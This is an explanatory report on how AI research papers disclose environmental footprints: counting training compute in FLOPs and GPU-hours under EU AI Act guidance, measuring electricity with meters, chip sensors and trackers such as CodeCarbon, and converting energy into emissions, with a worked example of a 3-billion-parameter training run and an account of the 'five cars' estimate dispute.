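# Environmental footprint reporting in AI research: what papers should disclose and how compute is counted

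## What a footprint disclosure is and how the idea arose

An environmental footprint disclosure states the resources that a piece of AI research consumed and the emissions it caused. It usually appears in a research paper or in the documentation released with a model. A full disclosure covers computing, electricity, greenhouse gases, water and a share of the impact of making the hardware, but most papers report only the type of processor and the hours it ran. Researchers began to ask for more in 2019, and much of how the field now calculates a footprint comes from their debates over the next few years.

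### From operations to emissions

A machine-learning model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. During training, a computer runs examples through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve the outputs. During inference, people use the finished model to produce answers, and the parameters no longer change. In both stages, a language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

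Inference probably uses more computing than training. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate by the chip maker Nvidia that inference makes up 80 to 90 per cent of the machine-learning workload. But the paper studies training, because a training run is a separate event and easier to investigate. Most of the early work also focused on training.

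Both activities consist of enormous numbers of simple additions and multiplications, which are counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A graphics processor (GPU) performs thousands of these at once, which is why researchers train on GPUs or similar chips such as Google's TPUs. The chips sit in a data centre, a building that supplies them with power and removes their heat.

Every disclosure rests on a chain of conversions. Divide the number of operations by the speed of the processors and the result is running time. Multiply running time by power draw and the result is the electricity that the computing equipment uses, its IT energy. Cooling and power conversion add an overhead, which operators express as power usage effectiveness (PUE): the data centre's total electricity divided by its IT energy. Grid carbon intensity, the emissions per kilowatt-hour of electricity in a given place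 and period, then turns electricity into CO2e, the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect as all the greenhouse gases emitted. Patterson and colleagues write the later steps as two formulas:

energy (kWh) = hours × number of processors × average watts per processor × PUE ÷ 1,000

emissions (tonnes CO2e) = energy (kWh) × kg CO2e per kWh ÷ 1,000

A recent review by Kim, Yoo and Chung (2025), in *Toward Sustainable Generative AI*, still gives the calculation in essentially this form.

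GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI trained in 2020, illustrates the chain of calculation. Its training took 3.14 × 10²³ operations. Each V100 GPU performed 24.6 trillion operations per second, a utilisation of about a fifth of the chip's peak speed. At that pace, 10,000 GPUs take 14.8 days, or about 3.55 million GPU-hours. At 330 watts per GPU, including memory, fans and host computer, the IT energy is about 1,170 megawatt-hours. A PUE of 1.10 raises this to 1,287 megawatt-hours, and a grid intensity of 0.429 kg per kilowatt-hour gives 552 tonnes of CO2e. OpenAI supplied the speed, the power draw and the PUE. The grid figure is less reliable because Patterson and colleagues used the US average instead of a value for the particular Microsoft data centre. The figure of 10,000 GPUs comes from an Nvidia press release, but it hardly affects the result because half as many GPUs would run for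 twice as long.

Water use can also be calculated from electricity use. Operators report water usage effectiveness (WUE), the litres a site uses per kilowatt-hour of IT energy, and power stations use water too. The footprint of hardware manufacture has to be calculated separately. Emissions from the electricity that runs the machines are called operational emissions, and those from making, transporting and disposing of the machines are called embodied emissions.

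From here on, this report uses a smaller, invented training run as its example. A laboratory trains a language model of 3 billion parameters on 1.2 trillion tokens, using 64 Nvidia H100 GPUs for 10 days, which is 64 × 240 hours, or 15,360 GPU-hours. A paper has to name the processor alongside this figure, because an hour on one chip can deliver many times the work of an hour on another. For example, the V100 has a peak of 125 trillion operations per second, compared with only 19 trillion for the slightly older P100.

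Many papers report only about this much. To estimate emissions, a reader still needs the power draw, the PUE and the carbon intensity of the grid. *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning* (Lacoste, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) lists data centres in Quebec at 20 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour and in Iowa at up to 736.6. At the higher figure, the same 15,360 GPU-hours would produce about 37 times the emissions in an otherwise identical data centre.

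### The first estimates and tools

*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) brought the subject to wide attention. The researchers, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, ran several published language models on their own GPUs for up to a day and sampled the power draw. They then estimated the emissions from full training, using the hardware and training times in the original papers, a PUE of 1.58 and the average carbon intensity of the US grid. Their estimates were 192 pounds of CO2e (87 kg) for the larger version of the Transformer, the 2017 design on which later language models build, and 1,438 pounds (652 kg) for BERT, a Google text model.

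One entry in their table was far larger than the others, at 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) for a neural architecture search, an automated procedure that tries thousands of candidate designs to find a better one. The same table put the lifetime emissions of an average car, including fuel, at 126,000 pounds, so the search's figure became known as "five cars".

A month later Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, turned to the incentives behind such numbers. In a sample of 60 papers from three leading conferences, between 75 and 90 per cent, depending on the conference, offered better accuracy as a main contribution. Few of those at the two more empirical conferences claimed better efficiency. Schwartz and colleagues gave the name "Red AI" to research that in effect buys accuracy with computing power, and they summed up its cost in a proportionality:

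Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

The computation needed to produce a result (R) grows with the computation per example (E), the size of the dataset (D) and the number of experiments run to tune the model's settings (H). Schwartz and colleagues wanted reviewers to count efficiency as a result in its own right, without forbidding computation-heavy work, which they thought valuable. This required a measure that laboratories could compare. Carbon emissions depend on the local grid, electricity use on the hardware, and running time on the hardware and whatever else the machine is doing. They therefore proposed that papers report the total number of floating-point operations.

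The proposal counts operations but leaves out memory, a weakness they partly conceded. Henderson, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints*, tested how well operation counts predict energy use by running an image 50,000 times through a range of image-recognition models and recording the electricity used. Operations explained about 8 per cent of the variation in energy across different designs, but 99.9 per cent among versions of a single design, VGG. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, give a physical reason: fetching data from main memory takes roughly 6,000 times the energy of one low-precision operation. Operation counts are therefore a good guide to energy use only within a family of models.

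Other researchers built tools to make energy use and emissions easier to report. Lacoste and colleagues published an online calculator that estimates emissions from the type of GPU, the hours used and the server's region. Henderson and colleagues found no carbon figures in a sample of 100 papers from the 2019 NeurIPS conference, and suspected this was partly because the data were a nuisance to collect. They wrote software that logs power draw while an experiment runs and generates a standard online appendix from the log. They ended their own paper with an example carbon statement, which lists 24.344 kWh of energy use and 8.021 kg of CO2e.

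### The dispute over the architecture search

The "five cars" figure was an estimate for a search that So, Le and Liang (2019) ran at Google to find an improvement on the Transformer, described in *The Evolved Transformer*. In 2021 Patterson and colleagues, a group that included So, Le and Liang, recalculated the search's emissions from internal data. They got 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the 284 tonnes Strubell and colleagues had estimated.

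Most of the gap came from a misunderstanding of the search procedure. So and colleagues had reported that the search took 979 million training steps. Strubell and colleagues assumed that each step trained the large Transformer on a full-size batch, the data a model processes in one step. The search actually ran on a small proxy task, with a smaller Transformer and a batch one-eighth the size, and Google's researchers scaled up only the best designs. This mistake made the estimate of computation 18.7 times too high. Differences in hardware and data centre account for the remaining factor of nearly five.

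| | Assumed by Strubell and colleagues | Actual search at Google | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in each step | Transformer (Big) | Transformer (Base) | 2.3 times too high |
| Batch size | 32,768 | 4,096 | 8 times too high |
| Processor | P100 GPU, 189 watts | TPU v2, 208 watts | 3.3 times too high |
| PUE | 1.58 | 1.10 | 1.4 times too high |
| Grid, kg CO2e per kWh | 0.433 | 0.431 | none |
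| Emissions | 284 tonnes | 3.2 tonnes | 88 times too high |

The TPU v2 draws slightly more power than the figure assumed for the P100, but it finishes the work in far fewer hours. The search ran in Georgia, where electricity was about as carbon-intensive as the US average, so the grid made little difference.

In the original table, Strubell and colleagues also estimated that the search would take 32,623 hours on a single TPU v2. Patterson and colleagues put the true figure at 32,633. Google had not published the chip's power draw, so the emissions column for that row stayed empty, and the GPU estimate became the headline figure. With the 208 watts that Google later disclosed and every other assumption unchanged, the TPU row gives about 4.6 tonnes, which is within a factor of 1.5 of the actual emissions.

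Google was correcting a figure about itself, and outsiders cannot check its power readings. But most of the correction comes from the proxy task, which readers can check in the 2019 paper. Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that the details were scattered across several subsections and hard to piece together, and they thank Strubell for suggestions on their own paper.

Outside estimates are usually much closer than the one that was wrong by a factor of 88. When Patterson and colleagues compared two online calculators with their own figures for several models, the calculators' results ranged from about half the true value to 2.4 times it. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) estimated training emissions for 292 models whose developers had published a total, and was within a factor of two for about 74 per cent of them and within a factor of three for about 82 per cent. This test probably overstates the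 accuracy of the estimates, since some developers calculate their published totals with similar rules of thumb. Still, a competent outsider who knows the hardware, the hours and the region will usually get the order of magnitude right. Large errors occur when the paper is unclear about what actually ran.

Many readers made a second mistake by taking the emissions from the search, which Google ran once, for the emissions from training a model. Patterson and colleagues calculated in 2022 that training the medium-sized model that the search discovered takes 120 TPU-hours and emits 2.4 kg, about 120,000 times less than the five cars. In *Misinformation by Omission* (2025), Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues trace the confusion to a widely shared tweet of the table and the press coverage that followed. Nine of the 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use that they examined in April 2025 still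 repeated the claim that training a language model emits as much as five cars. By then, the number was too low for large models. Google reports about 1,248 tonnes for its Gemma family of models, and Meta reports 11,390 tonnes for Llama 3, over 40 times the disputed estimate.

Patterson and colleagues concluded that authors should calculate and publish the energy use and emissions of their own compute-intensive work, so that nobody has to reconstruct the figures later. Some of their colleagues did so within months. *Primer* (2021), which describes another Google architecture search, reports in an appendix that the search produced 2.06 tonnes of emissions.

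### What a disclosure norm has to settle

Agreement that authors should report leaves three questions open, and the early papers answer each of them differently.

Schwartz and colleagues asked papers to report the number of operations, because operation counts can be compared fairly across laboratories. Patterson and colleagues asked for energy, CO2e, the number of processors and the training time.

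A footprint figure depends on its boundary, the rule for which runs, machines and life-cycle stages it includes. Strubell and colleagues went through the logs of a language-processing model that some of them had built the year before. Training it once emitted an estimated 39 pounds of CO2e. Developing it took 4,789 jobs over 172 days, or some 27 years of GPU time, and emitted an estimated 78,468 pounds, about 2,000 times as much. Either figure is a defensible answer to how much the model emitted.

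A reported power figure depends partly on how it was measured. For a P100 GPU training the large Transformer, Strubell and colleagues estimated 189 watts from software readings of processors and memory. Patterson and colleagues measured 296 watts. They ran a different implementation and counted everything in the rack, including the fans and the network switch.

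## Counting compute: operations and GPU-hours

Researchers usually report the computing used for a model in floating-point operations (FLOP) or GPU-hours. Converting between the two requires knowing how many operations per second the GPUs actually performed, which depends on the chip, the number format and how well the software kept the chip busy.

The most detailed official instructions for counting operations come from a law about the risks of AI, the European Union's AI Act, rather than from environmental policy. The Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models, and stricter duties if a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how companies should estimate that number, starting from either the hardware or the model. Both methods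 work just as well in a research paper.

### Starting from the hardware

The hardware-based method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of processors, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U their utilisation, the share of that peak the job achieved. The result, C, is the training compute in FLOP. In the example run, 64 H100 GPUs work for 10 days, or 864,000 seconds. The Commission puts the H100's peak at 989 trillion operations per second. At a utilisation of 40 per cent, the calculation is:

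64 × 864,000 s × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 2.2 × 10²² FLOP

If a laboratory adds or removes machines partway through, it applies the formula to each period separately and adds up the results.

The peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet, which lists several. The figure of 989 trillion applies to 16-bit numbers. The chip is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. Nvidia also advertises twice the speed for models in which half the parameters in each small block are zero, but ordinary training cannot use it. Using either of these faster figures for ordinary 16-bit training would about double the estimate.

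Utilisation is harder to estimate. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts it at 20 to 60 per cent for most language models. The chip loses the rest of its time waiting for data to arrive from memory or for earlier calculations to finish. Without a measured value, 15,360 H100-hours could therefore represent between 1.1 × 10²² and 3.3 × 10²² operations. The "GPU utilisation" that monitoring software displays measures only how much of the time the chip was doing something, so it can read close to 100 per cent while the chip runs at less than half its peak speed.

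One of the Commission's own examples shows how much can depend on this number. Model B, as the annex calls it, is an image generator with a billion parameters. Its documentation gave 200,000 GPU-hours on A100s, the generation before the H100. The Commission assumed a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and a utilisation of 50 per cent:

200,000 × 3,600 s × 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP

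The annex rounds this to 10²³. The Commission generally treats a model that can generate language, images or video as general-purpose if it exceeds that same threshold. At 40 per cent utilisation, the same GPU-hours would give 8.6 × 10²², which would put Model B below the threshold.

### Starting from the model

The architecture-based method needs no information about hardware. For a dense transformer, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, the approximation is:

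C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The 6 is the number of operations each parameter requires per token. The forward pass, which produces the model's output, takes two operations because the computer multiplies the parameter by an incoming value and adds the product to a running total. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model, takes about four, two to trace the error back to the previous layer and two to find how the error depends on the parameter. When developers freeze part of a model during training, the last two aren't needed, so a frozen parameter requires four operations per token instead of six. Inference uses only the forward pass, so it takes two operations per parameter per token.

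For the example run:

6 × 3 × 10⁹ × 1.2 × 10¹² ≈ 2.2 × 10²² FLOP

This matches the hardware-based result, but the match is weaker confirmation if the two methods are not independent. Laboratories commonly calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations per token, then dividing by the chip's peak speed. If they use 6 × P for the operations per token, the hardware-based method returns the architecture-based answer. The two methods are independent only when someone measures the chip's actual speed in another way.

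Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to use both, and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They suggest that companies report both figures and use the geometric mean, which at that average gap would be within about 20 per cent of either estimate. A much larger gap suggests that one of the counts has left something out. The hardware figure is normally the upper bound because it includes everything the machines did.

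The Commission is less demanding and lets companies use any method, provided that in their best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. They should also document their assumptions. For the example run, that margin covers about 1.5 × 10²² to 2.8 × 10²² operations. Two estimates that differ by a factor of 1.4 can both satisfy the rule if the true value lies between them.

### Where the formula breaks down

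The simple formula undercounts compute when a model processes very long texts. It omits attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with the ones before it. This work grows with the length of the context, the stretch of text the model handles at once. The Commission therefore limits the formula to "large" models, defined as those whose parameter count is well above one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. As worded, that condition excludes almost no models. A model with 3 billion parameters would meet it even with a context of a billion tokens.

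The wording looks like a slip, because the quantity that matters is the model's width, the number of values that represent each token inside the model. A standard transformer with n layers of width d has about 12nd² parameters, so its forward pass takes about 24nd² operations per token. Attention adds roughly 2nd times the context length. Dividing the second figure by the first shows how much the formula misses:

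share missed ≈ context length ÷ (12 × width)

A model with 3 billion parameters might have 28 layers and a width of 3,000. Attention would then add about 11 per cent to the operation count at a context of 4,000 tokens and double it at 36,000.

The error is usually small for large models because they are wider. Erben and colleagues checked the formula against a detailed calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, with around 5 per cent of the training on passages of 131,000. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, about 6 per cent below the detailed figure of 4.06 × 10²⁵. They recommend the detailed calculation for models that train mainly on passages longer than 100,000 tokens.

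Mixture-of-experts models cause a larger error. They contain many sub-networks but send each token through only a few, so P should be the number of parameters active for each token, not the total. For example, training a model that has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token takes about as many operations as the example run on the same data. Putting the total into the formula gives a count ten times too high.

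Repeated passes over the data can lead to the opposite error, an underestimate of compute. Model G in the Commission's annex has 2.6 billion parameters and a dataset of 61 billion tokens, but its developers ran through the dataset 164 times. D is therefore about 10 trillion tokens, and the training compute is about 1.5 × 10²³ operations. Using the dataset size as D would make the estimate too low by a factor of 164.

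Finally, the formula counts only the computation used to train on data, and some models also use a lot of computation to produce that data. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind described in 2017, learned by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, and training on the move took about 10¹¹. Counting only the training step would miss more than 99 per cent of the computation. Language models now also learn partly from their own attempts at problems, so a paper on such a model should count the tokens the model generated as well as those it trained on.

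### Which operations count

Before applying either method, a developer must decide which activities to include. For the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the Commission asks companies to include, as a general rule, all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes the computing used to generate synthetic data (training text or images produced by another model), unless the data are publicly accessible. Rejected samples also count, so a company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computing for all 100. When a developer merges the weights (learned parameters) of several models, the computing used to train those weights counts too.

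Companies may leave out evaluations and safety testing, since these only diagnose the model. They may also leave out failed experiments and exploratory research, which improve a model only through what people learn from them. The annex excludes the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a language model's answers during training. It also excludes the recomputation of activations, which are intermediate results of the forward pass that developers often delete to save memory and calculate again during the backward pass.

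The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, had already proposed a shorter set of rules in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. Its seven recommendations treat recomputed activations and discarded branches the same way as the Commission does, and permit approximations that together change the total by less than 5 per cent. Erben and colleagues build on the brief and count an operation only if it updates the final model's parameters or produces training input specific to that model.

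| Activity | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes | Not addressed | No |
| Generating public synthetic data | No | Not addressed | No |
| Training models that are later merged | Yes | Yes, if further training follows | Yes, with any shared base counted once |
| Discarded branches and failed experiments | No | No | No |
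| Training the teacher model in distillation | No | Not addressed | No |
| Running the teacher model in distillation | No specific rule | Not addressed | Yes |
| Training reward models | No | Not addressed | Usually no |
| Recomputed activations | No | No | Not addressed |

Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data can change a total noticeably. Erben and colleagues would leave it out because anyone can reuse such data, and because an auditor can hardly tell which model produced a given text. They concede that the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count, and the Commission followed the preamble. According to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, an article by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25 per cent of the pre-training compute budget. The article describes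 phi-4 as a relatively extreme case.

Compute is harder to count for distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Training the student can take very little computing. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of Google's BERT with about 3 per cent of the computing. Most of the computing that made the student good went into the teacher, so a count that omits the teacher makes the student look more efficient than it is. The article therefore lists three uses of compute that an account should consider: training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to produce the outputs.

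The case for leaving out the teacher's training is that nobody knows how much of it to assign to the student. Erben and colleagues make this point about auxiliary models in general, since there is no reliable way to trace how much of one model's ability came from the compute spent on another. Including the teacher's training also risks double counting. If one teacher serves five students and the paper for each student reports the teacher's full training, the combined total includes it five times. The compute for the teacher's outputs is easier to assign, because running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token. A sensible paper would report the student's training and the teacher's outputs as separate amounts, and name the teacher so that readers can look up its training compute.

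Small contributions do not need this much care. In one late stage of training Tülu 405B, the research institute AllenAI updated the model on pairs of better and worse answers while running a frozen copy for comparison. Erben and colleagues count six operations per parameter per token for the updates and two for the frozen copy. With 405 billion parameters and about 150 million tokens, that comes to 5 × 10²⁰ operations, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for training the original model.

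### A count built for thresholds

The annex leaves out a lot of real computing because the law uses operations to gauge how capable a model is. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that regulators should use the count to pick out models that may need closer scrutiny. The count is useful for this because a company can estimate it before training and outsiders can check it afterwards. The AI Act deals with energy separately, through a duty to document consumption.

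A model's training compute affects its legal status in the EU. A model trained with more than 10²³ operations is probably general-purpose, and above 10²⁵ the law presumes that it poses a systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The example run, at 2.2 × 10²² operations, is below both fixed thresholds, as is much academic work. The Commission raised the lower threshold after a public consultation, having decided that several small models in its draft were unrepresentative because non-commercial groups had trained them purely for research.

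The Commission does not appear to have revised the guidelines since July 2025, although it promised to review them when technology or experience made this necessary. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, current to 27 July 2026, keeps the threshold of 10²⁵ and links to the guidelines. Pressure for a change has grown. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. Meanwhile, enforcement began when the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the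 AI Office's first requests for information*).

None of these rules aims to measure environmental impact, and some exclude computation that uses electricity. A failed training run adds nothing to the legal count, though its electricity may belong in the footprint. Recomputing all the activations repeats the forward pass, which raises the work by a third, from six operations per parameter per token to eight, but the legal count stays the same. The Frontier Model Forum would also have a company report only the best of several variants of a model in each six-month period, which makes sense for a safety review but leaves out variants that also used electricity.

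The treatment of number formats matters most for energy. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues defend this by arguing that models with the same number of operations are almost equally capable in 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. But halving the number of bits typically doubles a chip's speed, so a job with the same operation count finishes in about half the time and uses much less electricity.

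The gap is wider for more radical formats. Erben and colleagues cite BitNet, which replaces most multiplications with very simple operations and cuts the energy used for arithmetic by a factor of 9 to 39. For such models, they suggest lowering the 6 in the formula to as little as 0.16, based on energy use. This is hard to reconcile with their rule that all precisions count equally, and it turns the operation count into a rough energy estimate.

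GPU-hours are closer to electricity use, because a processor draws power for as long as it runs, including while it waits for data. They say much less about how much work the processor did. At the speeds in the annex, and with the same utilisation, an H100 does 3.3 times as much in an hour as an A100. The example run's 2.2 × 10²² operations could appear in a paper as any of these totals:

| Processor | Number format | Peak speed, trillion FLOP/s | Utilisation | GPU-hours |
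|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 8-bit | about 1,980 | 40% | 7,680 |
| H100 | 16-bit | 989 | 40% | 15,360 |
| H100 | 16-bit | 989 | 20% | 30,720 |
| A100 | 16-bit | 300 | 40% | about 50,600 |

### What a paper should print

A reader can convert between the two units with the hardware formula, rearranged:

GPU-hours = C ÷ (H × U × 3,600)

To let readers convert between GPU-hours and operations, a paper has to give the exact processor, the number format, the assumed peak speed, the utilisation, and how the researchers measured that utilisation. It should also give the active and total parameter counts, the number of tokens processed including repeats, and the context length if it is long, so that readers can check the operation count independently. If the project had several stages on different hardware, the paper should report each stage separately.

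Erben and colleagues note that few developers report training compute, and that those who do often fail to explain how they calculated it. The explanation need not take much space. For the example run, this would be enough:

> The model is a dense transformer with 3 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, including repeats. Training took 240 hours on 64 Nvidia H100 GPUs (15,360 GPU-hours) and used 16-bit arithmetic. Each GPU averaged 40% of its peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, calculated from tokens per second. Training compute was 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, which covers only the final run and excludes recomputed activations.

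## Measuring electricity

To estimate electricity use from GPU-hours, researchers multiply them by the average power each GPU draws plus its share of the power drawn by the rest of the machine. They can get the power figure from an electricity meter, sensors inside the chips or the manufacturer's specifications. The easier methods leave out more of the machine's power use, and the choice of method alone can make an energy figure 30 per cent too low.

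### Meters

A meter between the wall socket and the plug measures all the electricity a computer draws, including what the memory, disks and fans use and what the power supply loses as heat. It doesn't measure equipment plugged in elsewhere, such as network switches and air conditioning, and it can't separate the electricity used by two jobs that share a machine. In *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, Fischer (2025) used a basic meter, a kind that can cost less than 10 euros, pointed a camera at its display and wrote software to read the digits.

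That arrangement does not suit a data centre, where operators can instead install power distribution units (the socket strips inside a rack) with a meter on each outlet. A measurement of the whole rack also includes the network switches, which is one reason Patterson and colleagues got a higher figure for the P100 than Strubell and colleagues. People who rent machines or share a cluster can rarely attach a meter, so most papers use less direct methods.

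### Sensors on the chips

Most Nvidia GPUs of the past decade have a sensor on the circuit board that measures the current flowing into the card. Software reads it through the NVML library or through nvidia-smi, a command that comes with the driver and uses the same library. The reading covers the whole card, including its memory, but nothing else in the computer. Intel's equivalent, RAPL, covers the host processor and main memory. *Ichnos+* (West, Moawad and colleagues, 2026) points out that users need special permissions to read RAPL and have to start recording before the job runs. RAPL's memory reading also covers the entire machine, even if other people are using part of it. Neither tool measures the power supply's losses or the electricity used by the computer's fans, the network or the building's cooling.

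Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested the Nvidia sensor on more than 70 GPUs. They ran a program that alternated between heavy load and idleness at controlled intervals, and compared the sensor with an external meter on the cards they could physically access. Nvidia's documentation gives the sensor's accuracy as within 5 watts, but the error was usually within about 5 per cent, which is 35 watts on a GPU that draws 700. Part of this error may come from the external meter, whose current reading has a tolerance of half an ampere, or 4 per cent at an ordinary load of 12.5 amperes. On any one card, the error was almost perfectly proportional to the power drawn, so the sensor is reliable for comparing two programs on the same card but less so for comparing cards.

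The timing of the readings can cause much larger errors. The A100's sensor averages the power over 25 milliseconds, then measures nothing for the next 75. The H100's "instant" reading works the same way, while its default reading is an average over the past second. If a program's busy and quiet phases line up with the sensor's cycle, the reading may capture only one of them. Yang and colleagues ran nine programs once each, including three standard machine-learning tasks, and used the sensor's readings without correction. The energy figures were wrong by 39 per cent on average.

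They then repeated each program 32 times, or for at least five seconds. On the A100, they also inserted eight short pauses so that the sensor would catch different parts of the work. They ran four such trials and discarded the readings from the warm-up. The average error fell to about 5 per cent, roughly the calibration error of the cards.

Timing hardly matters for a training run of several days. Each GPU's sensor goes through 8.6 million cycles in the 10 days of the example run, and the work is unlikely to stay in step with them. The calibration error remains, though it could average out over 64 cards if some read high and others low. However, both cards that Yang and colleagues used for the nine programs read about 5 per cent low. The timing problem is serious for short measurements, such as the energy a chatbot uses for one answer. *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that researchers have had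 to lengthen short GPU programs by several orders of magnitude to collect enough readings.

A paper should also name the exact power reading it used. On Nvidia's GH200, which combines a GPU and a host processor in one package, the "instant" reading covers both, although on other cards it covers only the GPU. Five of the seven earlier studies that Yang and colleagues examined gave no details of how they took measurements from these sensors.

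### Software trackers

A tracker is a program that runs alongside the job, reads the power sensors every few seconds, multiplies each reading by the time since the last one and adds up the results. The most popular tracker, CodeCarbon, had nearly 2 million downloads by September 2025. It uses NVML for the GPU and RAPL for the processor, or a table of rated power if it cannot read RAPL. Its result can also depend on whether it runs in *machine* mode, which counts everything the sensors measure, or *process* mode, which estimates one program's share. Readers therefore need to know which mode a paper used. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026), a comparison of AI coding agents, states that it used process mode.

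Fischer tested CodeCarbon 3.0.1 against the socket meter on a workstation with an Intel i9-13900K processor and an RTX 4090 desktop GPU. The test covered 50 trained models, from an image classifier with 2.5 million parameters to language models with about 24 billion. Each of the 30 image models classified pictures for two minutes, and each of the 20 language models answered prompts for 15 minutes. Fischer averaged three runs. CodeCarbon tracked changes in actual consumption well, but its figures were consistently 20 to 30 per cent too low.

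This is expected from a tool that can only read the processors' sensors. Dividing by 0.75 would bring most of these results close to the meter reading, but Fischer tested only one machine. The tool may miss a different proportion of the electricity used by a server that shares one set of fans and power supplies among eight GPUs.

When Fischer ran the image models on the host processor alone, without the GPU, the errors rose more than tenfold for nearly every model. For one model, CodeCarbon's error per 1,000 images rose from 12 watt-seconds to 5,225. These are absolute errors, and they rose partly because the processor needs more energy than the GPU for the same images.

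Units cause mistakes too. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million watt-seconds. *ML-EcoLyzer* (Miñoza, Laylo and colleagues, 2026), which presents another tracker, includes a formula that divides watt-seconds by 3,600 and labels the result kilowatt-hours, when it is in watt-hours.

The five tools that papers mention most often get their power figure in two different ways:

| Tool | Form | Source of the power figure | Main use |
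|---|---|---|---|
| CodeCarbon | Python library | Sensors, or rated power if they are unavailable | Logging a job as it runs |
| Carbontracker | Python library and command line | Sensors | Predicting the total for a training job in progress |
| experiment-impact-tracker | Python library | Sensors | Logging a job as it runs |
| Green Algorithms | Website | Rated power, memory size and PUE | Estimating any scientific computing job afterwards |
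| ML CO2 Impact | Website | Rated power | Estimating a training job afterwards |

Carbontracker can predict a run's footprint early enough for a researcher to stop the run, an ability that *GreenPassport* (2026) uses to distinguish it from CodeCarbon. Henderson and colleagues wrote experiment-impact-tracker for their 2020 paper, but its development slowed and CodeCarbon soon overtook it. Lacoste and colleagues' calculator, ML CO2 Impact, is the easiest of these tools to use and the least detailed.

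### Rated power and hours

Both websites rely on thermal design power, the amount of heat the manufacturer tells computer builders to plan for. Using this figure requires no access to the machine, so it works for a job that ended months ago. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026), a study of how well language models label laboratory test records, multiplies GPU-hours by GPU power in its appendix and calls the result a proxy.

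The proxy assumes that a chip draws the same power whatever it is doing. On Fischer's workstation, estimates from rated power were up to 40 per cent too high for small models, which kept the GPU only partly busy, and up to 40 per cent too low for large ones. The machine's highest average draw was 534 watts, while the ML CO2 Impact table assumed 300 watts for the GPU. Part of that gap comes from an error in the table, because Nvidia rates the RTX 4090 at 450 watts. Researchers who use rated power should get the figure from the manufacturer.

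West and colleagues offer a better method for people who can still reach the machine, or one like it. They measure its power at eleven levels of load, from idle to full, and fit a straight line:

power = slope × processor load + idle power

West and colleagues then apply the line to the job's log, which usually records load even if nobody recorded power. On three computing clusters, their estimates came within 10.8 per cent of the RAPL readings, much closer than those from software that uses the Green Algorithms method. The idle term matters because a machine draws power while it waits, and this amount can't be worked out from its rated power. They modelled only processors and memory, so GPU users would need to make their own measurements. The error is measured against RAPL, which is itself incomplete.

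An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so rated power alone gives 10,752 kWh for the example run. This leaves out the host processors, memory, fans and network equipment. An average of 0.85 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the host, gives a more realistic figure for the IT energy:

15,360 GPU-hours × 0.85 kW = 13,056 kWh

A paper that printed the lower figure without explanation would understate the IT energy by 18 per cent.

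### From the machine to the building

PUE adds the building's overhead, such as cooling, power conversion and lighting. At a PUE of 1.2, the example run comes to:

13,056 kWh × 1.2 = 15,667 kWh

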